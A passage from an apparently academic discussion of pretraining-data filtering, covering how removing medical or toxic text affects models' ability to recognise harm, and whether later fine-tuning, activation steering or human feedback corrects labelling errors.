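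Filtering out a subject has a different effect. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to pick out medical words. The classifiers did almost as well on models that had never trained on medical text as on unfiltered ones, and the small gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. This fits Rathi and Radford's view that such models recognise a missing subject by its unfamiliarity, a shortcut that doesn't work for abuse. *Deep Ignorance* similarly reports that filtering gives lasting protection against specialised knowledge but not against toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests.

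With repeated filtering, later models might therefore still identify a whole forbidden subject but would do poorly at separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology. They would probably also get worse at spotting polite abuse. A developer could avoid this decline by using the original labeller in every round, but that labeller would keep missing the same material.

A model may be able to recognise harmful text without being able to produce it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that models could still detect and explain harm after removal of the parameters most responsible for writing harmful answers. But those models had read harmful text during pretraining, so the result supports removing the ability to produce such text after pretraining more than it supports hiding the text from the start.

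### Correcting the model after pretraining

The inheritance claim is weakest for models that get a lot of training after pretraining. Developers usually collect human judgements of a model's answers then, and enough judgements on texts in D could override the labeller's. Li, Chen and colleagues found that some toxic pretraining text made later correction easier. When they shifted the models' internal activations away from toxicity during generation, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data produced less toxic text than models trained on none.

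A capable model may also avoid repeating some of the labeller's mistakes. A web corpus contains millions of people's opinions about what is rude, cruel or dishonest, and a model trained on them can learn both how people judge a text and how the labeller tagged it. The weak-to-strong experiments partly support this, but the gains were small for human preferences, where they would matter most for preference labels.

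Later training doesn't always undo the effects of filtering. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same offensive-language datasets, and the models pretrained on heavily filtered text still did worse. Wrong tags should be easier to correct than deletions, since the model was still trained on the text. Human feedback also tends to reach a model through a reward model, which may rely on surface features more than people do, or through a language model acting as judge. If that judge comes from the same family as the annotator, it could approve the errors that feedback was supposed to correct.
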